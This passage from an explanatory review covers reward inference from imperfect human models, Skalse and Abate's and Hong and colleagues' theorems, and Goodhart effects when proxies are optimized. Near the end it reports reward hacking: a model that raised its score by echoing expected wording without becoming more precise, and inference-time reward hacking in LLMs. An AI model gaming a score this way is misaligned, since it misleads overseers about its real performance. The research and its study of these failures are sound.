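This error about the dynamics is large, since a slippery floor diverts two moves in three. If it diverted only one move in fifty, the diagonal steps in reward B would have to be worth 99 and −99 for the example to work. As with the discount factor, the smaller the error, the more extreme the rewards have to be before it reverses a preference. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error of one percentage point in the probabilities of two outcomes changes the expected immediate reward by at most 0.02. But people sometimes face choices with rare and extreme outcomes, such as whether to have a risky operation.

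Small errors about how actions lead to a goal can also make the wrong explanation fit better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that captures the plan perfectly is right every day, but minor errors about the plan could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. A learner trained only to predict actions may then infer that the person enjoys boring tasks.

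### Inferring what the person believes

A learner could try to estimate beliefs and rewards together, but a high reward and an over-optimistic belief can explain the same action. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a prior whose strength represents how accurate they assume the demonstrator's beliefs about the world are. Their algorithms outperformed the leading methods of the time on simulated robot-control tasks. However, the researchers say that the prior only partly resolves the ambiguity, and the designer still has to choose its strength.

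Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead watch people do tasks whose rewards are already known, so only their beliefs have to be inferred. The learner then uses those beliefs to interpret behaviour on new tasks. It needs several training tasks, because any behaviour on a single task is consistent with the person believing that every action leads straight to the goal. In a simulated grid, the new method recovered the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs, while the standard method failed. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the new method.

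They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though they underestimated gravity, and the learner inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. An assistant then used each key press to work out where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thruster would take it there under the real physics. Players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, because the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped players even if those beliefs were wrong.

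The method assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs, that these beliefs stay the same, and that the learner's model of the physics is correct. Stable beliefs are a poor assumption for beginners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives general guarantees for people who are still learning, provided they are noisily rational, with an error that depends on how often they visited each situation. But the paper points out that a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which someone still learning does not.

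Another option is to watch the person under different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. On the grid, seeing someone walk on both floors would separate reward A from reward B. The paper's learner chooses the environments it expects to be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person acts optimally, up to a known level of noise, in every environment, which requires them to know how each one works. If the person falls somewhat short of this, the guaranteed limit on the learner's loss rises only in proportion to the shortfall.

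False beliefs also matter when people judge what an AI has done without fully understanding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an evaluator's belief as a list of how strongly they think the behaviour shows each of a set of features. With an exact model of these beliefs, a learner could recover the evaluator's values, though some ambiguity would remain. The paper relaxes this requirement so that the model need only be broad enough to represent all the values and feedback that are compatible with the true model. This is easier to satisfy, but the designer still has to be right that the model is broad enough.

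Even a learner that correctly infers a person's beliefs has to decide what to do when those beliefs are false. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or serve the preference they would have if they knew the facts.

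### Planning for dynamics that may be wrong

A learner can also allow for possible errors in its model of the dynamics and try to limit their effect. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a demonstrator who understands their own environment perfectly and a learner that wrongly assumes its environment works the same way. It starts from the standard method, which finds a reward and a policy that reproduce how often the demonstrator visits each state.

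In their simplest example, one action leads to a good place worth 1 per step and the other to a bad place worth −1 per step, and both places are permanent. Suppose the good action fails 5 per cent of the time in the demonstrator's environment, leading to the bad place instead, but never fails in the learner's. To match how often the demonstrator ends up in each place, the learner has to go to the bad place deliberately 5 per cent of the time, so it loses a tenth of the available reward.

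In general, the loss compared with a learner that faces no mismatch is at most γ·R·d/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in absolute size and d is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any one action. This bound shrinks in proportion to the error. It is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns whether the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly. Viano and colleagues bound the loss from a single policy, one that copies the demonstrator's visits in the environment where the learner trained, and they consider only rewards that depend on the state. Their bound is weak over long horizons. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the probabilities of two outcomes are each off by one percentage point, d is 0.02. The bound is then 1.8 out of a possible 20 when γ is 0.9, but 198 out of a possible 200 when γ is 0.99.

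Their robust method trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 5 per cent of the time in the example above, the learner attributes the visits to the bad place to the opponent, and the loss disappears. In grid simulations, the standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed close to the ideal. In some cases where the demonstrator's environment had little noise, the robust method was too cautious and did slightly worse than the standard one.

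The designer has to guess how large the mismatch is. If the guess is too low, losses grow with the mismatch as before, and if it is too high, performance suffers slightly. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning from recorded demonstrations alone. Its method chooses the task that best explains the demonstrations under the worst dynamics within a set distance of the recorded ones, and the designer still has to choose that distance.

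### Options the person did not have

Noisy rationality compares a person's choice with every other option in the choice set, so the learner needs the correct set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A learner that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack beside it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

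Suppose the shopper prefers the cheap pack by one unit, and buys it 73 per cent of the time when they notice both. If they overlook it on one trip in ten, the learner infers a preference of 0.65 units, which is too weak but in the right direction. The learner gets the direction wrong only if they overlook the cheap pack on more than about 32 per cent of trips. For a shopper whose preference is only 0.1 units, overlooking it on 5 per cent of trips is enough, but buying the wrong pack then matters little to them. If the shopper never notices the cheap pack, their purchases are no evidence of which pack they prefer. But after ten purchases, the learner will have raised the odds of a one-unit preference for the flashy pack, relative to a one-unit preference for the cheap one, by a factor of about 22,000.

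Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person demonstrated the best route among those they considered, and the learner inferred how much they minded lava and long routes. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when the error happens to help. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. In the table, "best option" means the best in the person's and the learner's sets combined, and the learner's set always includes it.

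| Options the learner assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the learner did enough to matter. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret, which is why the averages in the first two rows are exact opposites. Expected regret is therefore zero when the learner is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. In practice, a designer's errors may well lean one way. The spread of individual results was also much larger than the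 averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.49 in each of the first two rows.

The last row is the dangerous one because it is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. One case in it had a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person considered only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contained that route and several better ones that the person never considered. The chosen route was the longest in that set and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long route and lava.

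Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this case less likely. But assuming too many options can also do harm, as in the peanut example. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, and so missed one that avoided the lava altogether. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and the regret was 0.666.

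Economists who study choices such as travel routes also don't know which options a person considered. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) explains that a model that treats these options as unknown must allow for every possible subset, which for 20 routes is already more than a million. The paper proposes counting only the options that the person has chosen before. Under noisy rationality, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so leaving out some that the person did consider need not bias the estimate. If a shopper has only ever bought the flashy pack, the learner would have nothing to compare it with and would draw no conclusion. The drawback is that the learner can't learn anything about options the person has never tried.

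A robot can also ask about what the person may have overlooked. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that the first demonstrations leave unclear, then asks for new demonstrations in which the person attends to those features. It assumes that people were more rational about the features it pointed out than about the rest, and that both sets of demonstrations reflect the same reward function. If someone still can't see or control a feature after the robot mentions it, the robot will take their failure as even stronger evidence of what they want.

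## Lunar Lander players whose errors are modelled imperfectly

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether improving one makes the inferred reward more accurate. The theorems about discount factors and dynamics are discouraging because they apply however small the remaining error is. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives more reason for hope. It proves that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inferred reward, but also that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The paper then tests this on simulated people and on data from people playing Lunar Lander.

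Their measures of error differ from Skalse and Abate's. They measure the error in the human model as the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, given the person's true reward. By this standard, a model with a slightly wrong discount factor has a large error if it predicts behaviour very different from the person's. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred *reward parameters*, the numbers that define the reward function. If the true parameters are 1 and 2 and the learner infers 1 and 2.1, the error is 0.01.

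### A small error in the worst place

The negative theorem is that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, some human model within that divergence of the truth leads to a reward error greater than half the largest possible squared distance. The proof uses a model that differs from the person exactly at the actions the learner observes.

Suppose a person steering a craft can choose among a million slightly different angles. The learner sees the person choose ten different angles, each of which had a probability of about one in a million whatever the person's reward. The learner's model of the person is perfect except under one badly wrong reward, where it makes those ten angles ten times as likely as they really are and all the others very slightly less likely. Under that reward, the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction is only about 0.00007.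 But according to the model, the ten observations together are ten billion times as likely under the wrong reward as under any other, so the learner infers the wrong reward.

Hong and colleagues call their construction contrived, which seems fair because the model has to favour the angles that the person later chooses. If the person made ten new choices, the chance that any of them would be a favoured angle is about one in ten thousand. Real biases don't depend on which actions a learner will later record. Still, the theorem shows that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee an accurate reward.

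### When a better model guarantees a better reward

The positive theorem adds a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For each possible reward, the human model gives the observed behaviour some probability. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of this probability, plotted against the reward parameters, forms a single hill that curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. If c is large, the fit gets worse quickly as we move away from the best reward. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

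With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's choices if the reward parameters are θ. The true parameters are θ*, and the learner picks the θ̂ that makes L as large as possible. Let D be the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction at θ*. Then

(c/2)·‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ D.

The first step holds because the hill falls away from its peak at least at the rate set by c. The second step holds because no prediction can fit the person's behaviour better than a perfect one, and D is how much worse the prediction at θ* fits than a perfect one. Multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem.

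The condition fails when very different rewards explain the same behaviour about equally well, because the hill then has a flat ridge or more than one peak. In the earlier example, the detour gives a reward of a immediately and b one step later. A learner that knows neither number can't distinguish between the many pairs that give the detour the same value. These pairs form a ridge along which the fit doesn't change, so c is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

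A designer can force a unique answer, for instance by having the learner choose the smallest reward that fits, but that answer may still be wrong. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90, an a of −0.4 and a b of 1 values the detour at 0.5. The smallest pair that gives the same value is roughly a = 0.28 and b = 0.25. Even with a perfect human model, the learner would infer that the person enjoys the first step, when in fact they dislike it.

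If the designer supplies b, the ridge disappears and the theorem applies. The table shows the theorem's guarantee for the two people from the earlier example. Both are noisily rational with a β of 1 and a discount factor of 0.90, which the learner assumes is 0.91. c depends on which rewards the learner considers. The detour can be worth between −1 and 1 in the first column and between −15 and 15 in the second.

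| | Small rewards | Large rewards that nearly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| True a and b | −0.4 and 1 | −895 and 1,000 |
| How often the person takes the detour | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| How often the model predicts they would, given the true reward | 62.5% | 99.99997% |
| KL divergence | 0.000012 | 0.06 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.0000003 |
| Largest squared error in a that the theorem allows | 0.00012 | about 390,000 |
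| Actual squared error in a | 0.0001 | 100 |

The guarantee is nearly as tight as possible in the first column. It is useless in the second, even though the divergence is still modest, because c is tiny when a person almost always makes the same choice. Someone who takes the detour 99.3 per cent of the time behaves almost identically to someone who takes it 99.99997 per cent of the time, so their behaviour reveals little about how much they value it.

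Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it normally holds. They also say that the assumption that a single reward fits the data best is false in most real-world cases. Both objections concern the same problem, since a strongly log-concave function can have only one maximum. They are right that this is the weak point of the positive theorem. The condition is most plausible for simple choices between options whose features the learner knows, and least plausible for long tasks in which the learner has to work out when the rewards arrive.

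### What a linear bound allows

Even with proportional growth, errors can be large if the constant is large. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on how far a person's behaviour can differ from the model's predictions when the model is wrong about their myopia. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound allows a KL divergence of about 9.1. A model that predicted all five actions with equal probability would have a divergence of at most log 5, or about 1.6. So for this small error, the bound doesn't rule out a model that does much worse than guessing.

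The real divergence is smaller. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.90 and 9.09 at 0.89, so the value of any action differs by at most 0.91 between the two factors. For a noisily rational person with a β of 1, the divergence is therefore at most 0.91²/2, or about 0.41. This limit also shrinks faster than the error. If the learner assumed 0.899 instead of 0.89, the limit would be about 0.005.

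That is better news for anyone trying to improve a human model, but it still has to be multiplied by 2/c. When total rewards can reach 10, one action can be worth 10 more than the only alternative, and a person with a β of 1 would then pick the worse one about once in 22,000 times. Allowing for such a person would make 2/c about 44,000. Under a linear bound, halving the error in the model therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the error in the reward, but the limit may be so high that halving it achieves nothing.

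### Simulated biases and ten human players

Experiments can show how large the errors in the inferred reward are outside the worst case. Hong and colleagues began with three gridworlds, small environments in which a simulated person moves between squares. Some of the simulated people were myopic, and others had an *illusion of control*, meaning they overestimated how reliably their actions would work. The researchers varied the gap between the person's bias and the learner's model of it, and compared the error in the inferred reward with the KL divergence. They did the same with simulated biases in Lunar Lander, where control is continuous and exact calculation is no longer possible.

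They also used data from ten human players of Lunar Lander. They trained a policy to imitate the players, a technique called behavioural cloning, and treated the cloned policy as the person. The cloned policy gave them a probability for every action, which they needed to calculate a KL divergence and couldn't get from a recording of key presses.

In agreement with the positive theorem, the inferred reward became more accurate as the human model did, and the dramatic failures described by the negative theorem did not appear. This is the best evidence that ordinary biases are less dangerous than adversarial ones. The evidence from human players is limited, though. A policy cloned from ten people blends their habits, so it may hide errors that each player makes consistently but in different directions. Landing a spacecraft also has one obvious goal, whereas a value learner would be most useful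 where people's goals are unclear.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had earlier compared a wider range of biases. They started from the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a situation is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part at a time. Lowering the discount factor makes a simulated person myopic. Changing the probabilities of outcomes makes them optimistic, pessimistic or prone to an illusion of control. To model the illusion of control, they raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If a step really succeeds 80 per cent of the time and slips to either side 10 per cent of the time each, a person with n = 2 thinks it succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

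They tested these people in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner began with all 64 equally likely and updated by Bayes' rule. When it assumed noisy rationality and the person was biased in some other way, it could give the true reward a lower probability than it had at the start, so it would have done better to ignore the person.

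For example, a person in a gridworld can reach a nearby reward or a larger one further away. They plan only four steps ahead, so they never consider the larger reward and go to the nearby one. A learner that assumes the person is noisily rational infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one, since otherwise the person would have gone to the distant one. Each further trip makes the learner more confident of this.

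The learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases it comfortably beat a learner that assumed noisy rationality. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others discounted the future steeply. A learner that mistook either kind of myopia for the other still inferred rewards better than one that assumed no myopia. Skalse and Abate cite this study as confirming that errors in the inferred reward shrink as misspecification does.

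Unlike the theorems about discount factors, these experiments limited the learner to 64 reward functions, each with three parameters that could take only four values. The learner therefore could not infer a cost of 905 and a benefit of 1,000 that nearly cancel. The true reward was also always among the 64. The study shows that approximate human models work well when the designer already knows roughly what the rewards look like, and Skalse and Abate would also expect fewer problems in that case.

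Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, which is another reason to model biases well. In a driving simulation, a car could merge between two others or leave the road to overtake. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged whatever their reward, so the learner found out almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road if they cared enough about speed. Watching them gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward among four possibilities. But the learner knew exactly how far ahead these drivers planned, and the researchers say a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

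### Close in size and opposite in ranking

Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure errors in the reward. If one person prefers the first of two options by 0.01 and another prefers the second by 0.01, their preferences are opposite, but the squared distance between 0.01 and −0.01 is only 0.0004. Preferences of 1 and 100 for the same option give the same ranking, yet the squared distance between them is 9,801. A learner can make this second kind of error just by getting β wrong. Skalse and Abate count it as harmless, although it is very large by Hong and colleagues' measure.

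The same mismatch explains Skalse and Abate's theorem that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in behaviour. They first prove that a model is robust if and only if distant reward functions always lead to distant policies. If two distant rewards lead to almost the same policy, a person could behave exactly as the model predicts, except that their behaviour under those two rewards is swapped. This person never differs much from the model, but if they have either of the two rewards, the learner infers the other one. Every continuous model has such a pair, because a very slight preference and its opposite have a STARC distance of 1 but, as the detour showed, lead to almost the same behaviour.

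The person with swapped behaviour is about as artificial as the model with ten favoured angles. But small changes in observed behaviour can also come from sampling error, because a learner has to estimate a policy from a limited number of choices. If someone has a preference of 0.01 and a β of 1, the learner would need about 160,000 observations before their choices were likely to differ from chance by two standard errors, compared with about 70 for a preference of 0.5. So the learner is most likely to confuse opposite preferences when little is at stake.

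Skalse and Abate accept in their longer paper that the proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely. A simple ban on small rewards does not work because of potential shaping, but a designer could set a minimum for the reward that remains once the shaping is removed. Suppose an option is always worth at least half a unit more or less than the alternative. With a β of 1, people then choose it either more than 62 per cent or less than 38 per cent of the time, so the learner could reverse the preference only if behaviour changed by at least 24 percentage points.

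That assumption is less demanding than it sounds. People are often nearly indifferent between two options, but the STARC distance can reach 1 only if they are nearly indifferent between all the policies open to them. If someone has strong preferences about most things and a weak one about breakfast, getting the breakfast preference wrong hardly changes the distance.

### Where the two sides disagree

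The two negative results are compatible, since both show that a small change in behaviour can cause a large error in the reward, though each uses its own measure. The positive theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem on small changes in behaviour either, because a small error in parameters can make the ranking completely wrong, as when a learner confuses 0.01 with −0.01.

Which of them matters depends on what the system does next. Suppose a reward function adds up the amounts of various things, each multiplied by a parameter, and every parameter is off by at most 0.01. If no policy can collect more than 10 units in total, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most 0.1, and even full optimization loses at most 0.2. If a policy can collect 10,000 units, the maximum loss rises to 200. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some test environments amplify small errors in the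 reward. A system that learns a weak preference from individual meals and then plans a million of them could lose thousands of units because of an error of 0.01.

A large error in parameters may also do little harm. When Chan and colleagues used a second inference method on the drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the inferred reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true one (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). A car that optimized the inferred reward still achieved a normalized return of 0.86. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the similarity was almost perfect and the return was 0.94. Neither side's theorems predict how much a particular system will lose in a particular environment.

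The theorems about discount factors and dynamics are harder to dismiss than the one about small changes in behaviour, because they don't depend on rewards near zero. But they address a different question from Hong and colleagues' positive theorem, because a small error in a parameter of the human model can produce a large error in its predictions. If the detour gives a reward of −905 followed by 1,000, a noisily rational person with a discount factor of 0.90 and a β of 1 takes it less than 1 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 would predict, from the same reward, that they take it more than 99 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is about 4.9, so the learner's model is very bad by Hong and colleagues' standard.

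The disagreement is about what to expect in practice. Hong and colleagues take their results to show that work on better human models is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate expect that it will be very difficult, and "perhaps even prohibitively difficult", to guarantee accurate inferences about real people. They could both be right, since better models can reduce errors on average without providing a guarantee. But they do disagree about whether behaviour usually singles out one reward, and there the evidence favours Skalse and Abate, at least for tasks with many steps, where shaping alone produces infinitely many rewards that fit equally well.

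A designer can check whether a better human model would help a particular learner by searching for rewards that differ greatly from the inferred one but explain the behaviour almost as well. If there are none, improving the human model should make the inferred reward more accurate. If there are many, even a perfect human model would not be enough to identify the right reward, and the learner would need a different kind of evidence, such as how the same person behaves when their actions have different effects.

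## Gridworld agents that optimize a slightly wrong reward ever harder

Once a learner has inferred a somewhat wrong reward, the harm depends on how hard the system optimizes it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured this in thousands of small simulated problems in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They made up both the true reward and the proxy, so the study tests the effect of optimization on its own, without people or models of human rationality.

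### How often the true reward falls

The study used four kinds of problem. In the gridworlds, an agent moved around a square grid in which two corners ended the task. In the cliff worlds, it had to reach a goal at the far end of a cliff, and every move beside the edge carried a 50 per cent risk of falling. In the random problems, which had up to 512 states, chance determined where each action led. In the tree problems, each action led further along a branching path that either ended the task or looped back to the start.

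For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁. They treated R₀ as the true reward and blended it with R₁ to make ten proxies of the form (1 − t)·R₀ + t·R₁. A proxy is nearly right when t is close to 0, but it has little to do with the true reward when t is close to 1, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The researchers then optimized each proxy at 27 strengths, using two methods that start from random behaviour and gradually make the agent's choices less random. One method was noisy rationality, with an inverse temperature of up to about 100.

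This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization became stronger. In the other 80.7 per cent, it ended at its highest level, so strong optimization of a wrong reward often does no worse than weak optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which this is certain. If a proxy adds the same constant to every true reward, all its numbers are wrong, but it still ranks every output correctly.

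Even if the true reward never drops, a run can still lose a lot, because the true reward may level off far below what the best policy would earn. The same paper reports an example from Wahi (2026), in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a model's score for explaining its findings from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had learned to echo the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects. The study's measure would have recorded no drop, because the true reward stayed the same while the proxy rose.

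The 19.3 per cent figure is also not the chance that a slightly wrong reward will backfire, because many of the proxies were very wrong and a mistaken model of a person is unlikely to distort a reward in the same way as random blending. Most of the drops were also small. In follow-up tests on random problems, the fitted average drop, including runs with no drop, was at most about 3 per cent of the gap between the worst and best policies, even for the most distant proxies. Closer proxies tended to produce smaller drops that began later, but distance explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop and 12 per cent in its timing. The number of states made no significant difference.

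### Why a wrong reward helps at first

To explain the drops, Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. A policy's return is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function is therefore a direction, and the return measures how far a point lies in that direction. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. For any reward function, at least one of the best policies is a corner.

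The researchers measure the error in a proxy by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, ignoring harmless differences as STARC distance does. A steepest-ascent optimizer starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction, so the true reward must also rise if the angle is less than 90 degrees.

The path eventually reaches a side of the polytope, because an agent can't take an action with a frequency below zero. It then follows that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may rise or fall from there. Each new side turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

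Under full optimization, the path ends at the corner that is best for the proxy. Slightly turning the proxy's direction usually leaves the same corner best. But if two corners are nearly tied, a slight turn can change which one is best, and the new one may be a very different policy.

### Three options and a near tie

Suppose an agent chooses one of three options with true values of 0, 1 and 0.2. The proxy scores the first two correctly but scores the third at 0.99 in one version and 1.01 in another. The agent is noisily rational with respect to the proxy. At an inverse temperature of 2, its probabilities of choosing the three options under the first version are in the ratio 1 : 7.39 : 7.24. The expected true value is then (7.39 + 0.2·7.24)/15.63, or about 0.57.

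| Inverse temperature | Expected true value if the proxy scores the third option at 0.99 | Expected true value if the proxy scores it at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.2 |

The two versions do almost equally well under weak optimization, but under strong optimization one reaches the best possible result and the other does worse than random choice.

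Both versions overrate the third option by about 0.8. Both also point about 49 degrees away from the true reward, though only one degree away from each other. The loss of 0.8 units of true value therefore comes from a large error that both versions share, and the 0.02 change only determines whether strong optimization exposes it. If every score had been within 0.01 of the true value, full optimization could have lost at most 0.02.

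The polytope here is a triangle with one option at each corner. Both paths start at the centre and move away from the first option. They reach the opposite side at almost the same point, where the agent picks the second and third options about half the time each and the expected true value is 0.60. Then one path turns towards the second option and the other towards the third.

A reader commenting on the researchers' blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. The reader cites the story of British officials who paid for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes. The payment was a reasonable proxy until the farms appeared, after which it wasn't even approximately right.

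The objection is a good one because the angle between two rewards depends on all situations, including those that nobody has reached yet. A reward that fits ordinary behaviour perfectly, like the one inferred for the retirement savers, can still be at a large angle to the true reward. Results about proxies at a small angle don't cover that case.

### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to decide when to stop optimizing. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and let α be the angle between the proxy and the direction the policy is moving. While α + θ is below 90 degrees, every reward that could be the true one is still rising. Once the sum exceeds 90 degrees, at least one of them is falling, so training should stop.

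The designer can check this without seeing the true reward. The proxy rises fastest per unit of distance when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy moves at an angle α to that direction, the proxy rises at cos α times that rate. The designer therefore stops as soon as the proxy's rate drops below sin θ times the maximum.

If the bound θ is correct, the true reward never falls during training. On a path where the proxy's rate of increase only slows, as it does on the steepest route, the rule also picks the stopping point with the best worst-case true reward. If the rate sometimes increases, the rule may stop too soon.

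No drops occurred in the tests with this rule, but it gave up a lot of true reward compared with full optimization. The average loss was about 10 per cent in the random problems, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 per cent in the ordinary gridworlds and 44 per cent in the cliff worlds. Gridworlds with a penalty-free path to the goal lost about 41 per cent. Losses varied widely, with half of the random problems losing almost nothing and some runs losing nearly everything.

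Early stopping often gave less true reward than full optimization, even when full optimization made true reward drop. In runs with such a drop, the researchers' fitted line suggests that stopping early was better only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies. The results varied widely around that line.

The three options show why the rule gives up so much true value. With a bound of 50 degrees, it stops both versions when they reach the side of the triangle, at an expected true value of about 0.60. This prevents a loss of 0.4 units in the version heading for the third option, but it also prevents a gain of 0.4 units in the version heading for the second. The designer would need a bound of about half a degree to let the version heading for the second option continue, but the actual angle is 49 degrees.

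Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule when avoiding a fall is essential. They also suggest a more promising use, which is to learn more about the true reward when the agent reaches the stopping point. In this example, the agent could continue safely after learning only whether the second or the third option is better. They prove that if each round of new information shrinks the bound towards zero, the process ends at the policy that is best under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues similarly propose that AI systems keep learning people's preferences. They present this as an alternative to early stopping and other constraints on an AI's capabilities, which also limit its usefulness.

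### Where the bound comes from

If the designer sets the bound θ too low, the true reward could, in the worst case, fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or by asking experts to evaluate outcomes.

A value learner can't rely on the stopping rule's guarantee unless its human model is right. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a learner with a slightly wrong discount factor isn't guaranteed a STARC distance below 0.5, or an angle below 60 degrees. If the bound were 60 degrees, training would have to stop as soon as the path bent more than 30 degrees away from the proxy, and if it were above 90 degrees, training could not start.

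In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They rely partly on Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which considers what happens as selection keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. Further selection helps if those scores come mostly from exceptional quality, but becomes useless or harmful if they come mostly from exceptional errors. To tell which case applies, a developer would have to know how the largest errors are distributed. Maier and colleagues say this is impossible because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. They want a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI, such as stopping early with a safety margin or restricting what the model can represent.

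The argument's step from "nobody can write the goal down" to "nobody can measure the errors" is too quick. People can judge whether an outcome is good without having a formula for what they value, and a sample of these judgements gives some information about the errors. The argument is much stronger for extreme errors, since ordinary samples hardly ever contain the outputs in which they occur. But this is also a problem for the proposed remedy, because a developer who can't tell even roughly where the danger begins won't know how large a safety margin to leave.

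### Finding the peak from a sample

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that measurement can reveal how far to optimize a proxy. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to calculate the amount of optimization at which the true reward peaks. For best-of-N, this amount is the number of candidates. In the main test, small reward models acted as proxies and a stronger one supplied the "true" scores, for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found settings that reached the peak when the true reward rose and then fell, and the best setting was no optimization when the true reward only fell as the proxy was optimized.

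People could never score ten million answers, although the method needs fewer. A more serious problem is that the algorithm relies on a theorem that, as optimization gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it can't hold for all such rewards. Suppose an answer has a true value of 1 if its proxy score is in the top tenth but not the top thousandth, or if it is in the top millionth, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value under best-of-N then rises from about 0.10 for one candidate to 0.95 for 50, falls to 0.01 for 10,000 and rises again to 1.00 for ten million.

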